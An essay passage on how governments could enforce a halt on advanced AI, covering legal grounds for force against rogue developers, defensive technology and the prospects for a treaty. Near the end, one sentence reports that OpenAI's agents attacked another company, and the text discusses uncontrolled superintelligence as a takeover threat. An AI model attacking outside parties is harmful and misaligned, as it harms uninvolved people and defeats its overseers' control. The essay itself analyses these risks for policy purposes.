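Plan A would try to spread power by replacing the race with a slowly rising limit on capability, giving middle powers a share of compute, and making companies publish the research behind their models. Any company with as much compute could then build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

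Alexander is less confident. A government could adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, but drop the duty to publish research, which spreads it. Publishing the research would also give the start-up in case (b) the methods it needs. MIRI's draft forbids publishing such work for that reason, so it is better at stopping outsiders but worse at preventing a monopoly. No design can fully avoid this trade-off as long as the knowledge that would help an honest competitor catch up would also help a rogue developer.

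Other countries may fear the enforcers as much as the developers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. They suggest that Washington show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. An enforcement coalition would have to do something similar, because a country that halted its own projects while the enforcers continued theirs would have to trust them not to use their AI against it.

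A body with its own army would be even more frightening, but governments have never been keen to create one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts that in 1944 American international lawyers discussed a force the new world organisation could use immediately against an aggressor. Within months, the negotiators settled for national contingents. Article 43 of the UN Charter left the size and readiness of these contingents to later agreements, which nobody has ever concluded. An AI enforcement body would probably have to borrow its soldiers too, which would make it less able to become a tyranny but also less able to act against a great power.

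### Force on another state's territory

Suppose a haven refuses to close the start-up, and trade limits have failed. In October 2026, Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* asked what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI. (The Latin means "agreements must be kept", to which the blog's title adds "by AI".)

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists three exceptions: the host state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using force acts in self-defence.

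A government that wants a secret group stopped but lacks the means can ask for help, so outside enforcement would have its consent. The hard case is a state that gives such a group a haven.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers think it also covers an imminent attack, though they disagree about what counts as imminent. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and the developer may have a peaceful aim, such as curing cancer. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* nevertheless relies on Article 51, on the grounds that superintelligence would threaten everyone and might develop too fast for states to wait. It would allow military action against non-party states as well as parties.

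That stretches the law considerably. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A new treaty couldn't easily change the rule for states that haven't joined it, because it wouldn't bind them and the Charter takes priority over other agreements. Among members, the article might work better as consent given in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

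Some governments claim a right to attack armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Terranova traces versions of this argument through Israel's attacks in Lebanon, Turkey's in northern Iraq and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The doctrine is controversial, and it applies only after an armed attack or when one is imminent. Using it against AI development would extend it further.

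Terranova writes about groups that attack using AI. She expects poor countries to be the least able to stop such groups, and fears that stronger states would treat this as permission to use force there. She mainly proposes dropping "unable" as a ground for using force and keeping "unwilling". Applied to rogue developers, this would protect a country that was trying to find the secret group in case (d), but not the haven in case (b). A government that can't stop a developer and refuses foreign help is a difficult case between these two, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is hiding something.

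The Security Council has the clearest authority, because under Article 39 it can declare a threat to the peace and then impose sanctions or authorise force. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on responses to hacking, notes that this threshold is lower than the one for self-defence. The Council can lawfully authorise a blockade that would be illegal if one state imposed it alone. It could therefore act against a training run before anyone was hurt, but any of its five permanent members could use its veto to protect a company, an ally or itself.

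Scher and colleagues defend stating openly in a treaty that force may be used. They think a clear threat is more likely to deter someone who wrongly believes that superintelligence would be good for them, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that attackers must not seize territory or change a government.

The later review that the draft requires couldn't undo a mistaken attack, and such mistakes might be common. Suppose one in fifty suspicious data centres is really training a forbidden model, and intelligence agencies judge each site correctly 95% of the time. Only about 28% of the sites they identified as training a forbidden model would actually be doing so. Governments would need much better evidence, ideally from an inspection, before attacking.

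An attack could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the project. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Those centres served clients on several sides of the world's political divides. If the start-up rented space in such a centre, bombing the centre might also cut off a bank or a hospital.

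The worst outcome would be a war between major powers. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a study by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, of how Washington might respond if China was about to build human-level AI first. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls bombing the most dangerous option. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage can be self-defence. That argument is reasonable when the target is a state trying to dominate the world, but much weaker when the target is a start-up or a group of volunteers with no such aim, because the attack would still fall on the country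 that hosts them.

### Stronger defences

Governments could instead try to make society harder to hurt. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Companies could use AI to find and repair flaws in their software. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective masks and keep power grids running when their computers fail.

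Defences like these don't require anyone to find the developer, persuade its host state, watch researchers or bomb anything. They would protect people from criminals using an open-weight model as well as from the secret group.

Defenses work best when defenders have better AI than attackers. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking, which would give defenders a few months to find flaws first. But people also have to install the fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

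Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because a new pathogen can spread worldwide before scientists develop a vaccine. Defence is least promising against a superintelligence that nobody controls. It could find weaknesses people had missed, including in defences built before it existed. Defenders might need a superintelligence of their own, which the agreement would forbid and which might be just as hard to control.

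A halt would also gradually remove the defenders' advantage, because their best AI would stop improving while rogue developers caught up. The agreement could allow more work on narrow defensive systems, such as tools that only repair software, although a tool that finds flaws also helps attackers. Better defences would make misuse less worrying and give governments less reason to police everyone who has an open model, but they are a poor substitute for preventing a system that could defeat them.

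### Whether governments could agree now

In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued that the political economy of AI currently makes binding, enforceable coordination between governments "close to impossible".

They think the United States has no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. They also think China can't accept inspections that expose confidential model weights and training processes to outsiders. If they are right, the inspections in MIRI's draft look unacceptable to Beijing. In their view, middle powers want investment and access to the technology more than strict rules, and international institutions lack both the technical skill and the power to enforce anything.

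Events since March mostly support Wilkinson and colleagues. The United States and China have begun a dialogue, but neither has accepted a binding limit. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council about AI in September, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control. Wilkinson and colleagues do accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, so their argument counts less against export controls on chips than against universal membership.

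They expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. Governments should therefore prepare now by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. Companies would need tested ways to shut models down, and officials would need private channels to their foreign counterparts.

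This plan needs a crisis that changes governments' minds but leaves them able to act. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no one to negotiate. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, and the response so far has been talks, temporary pauses by OpenAI and a voluntary accord.

A larger disaster might achieve more, but perhaps not quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on warning one another about such accidents that September, but did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994.
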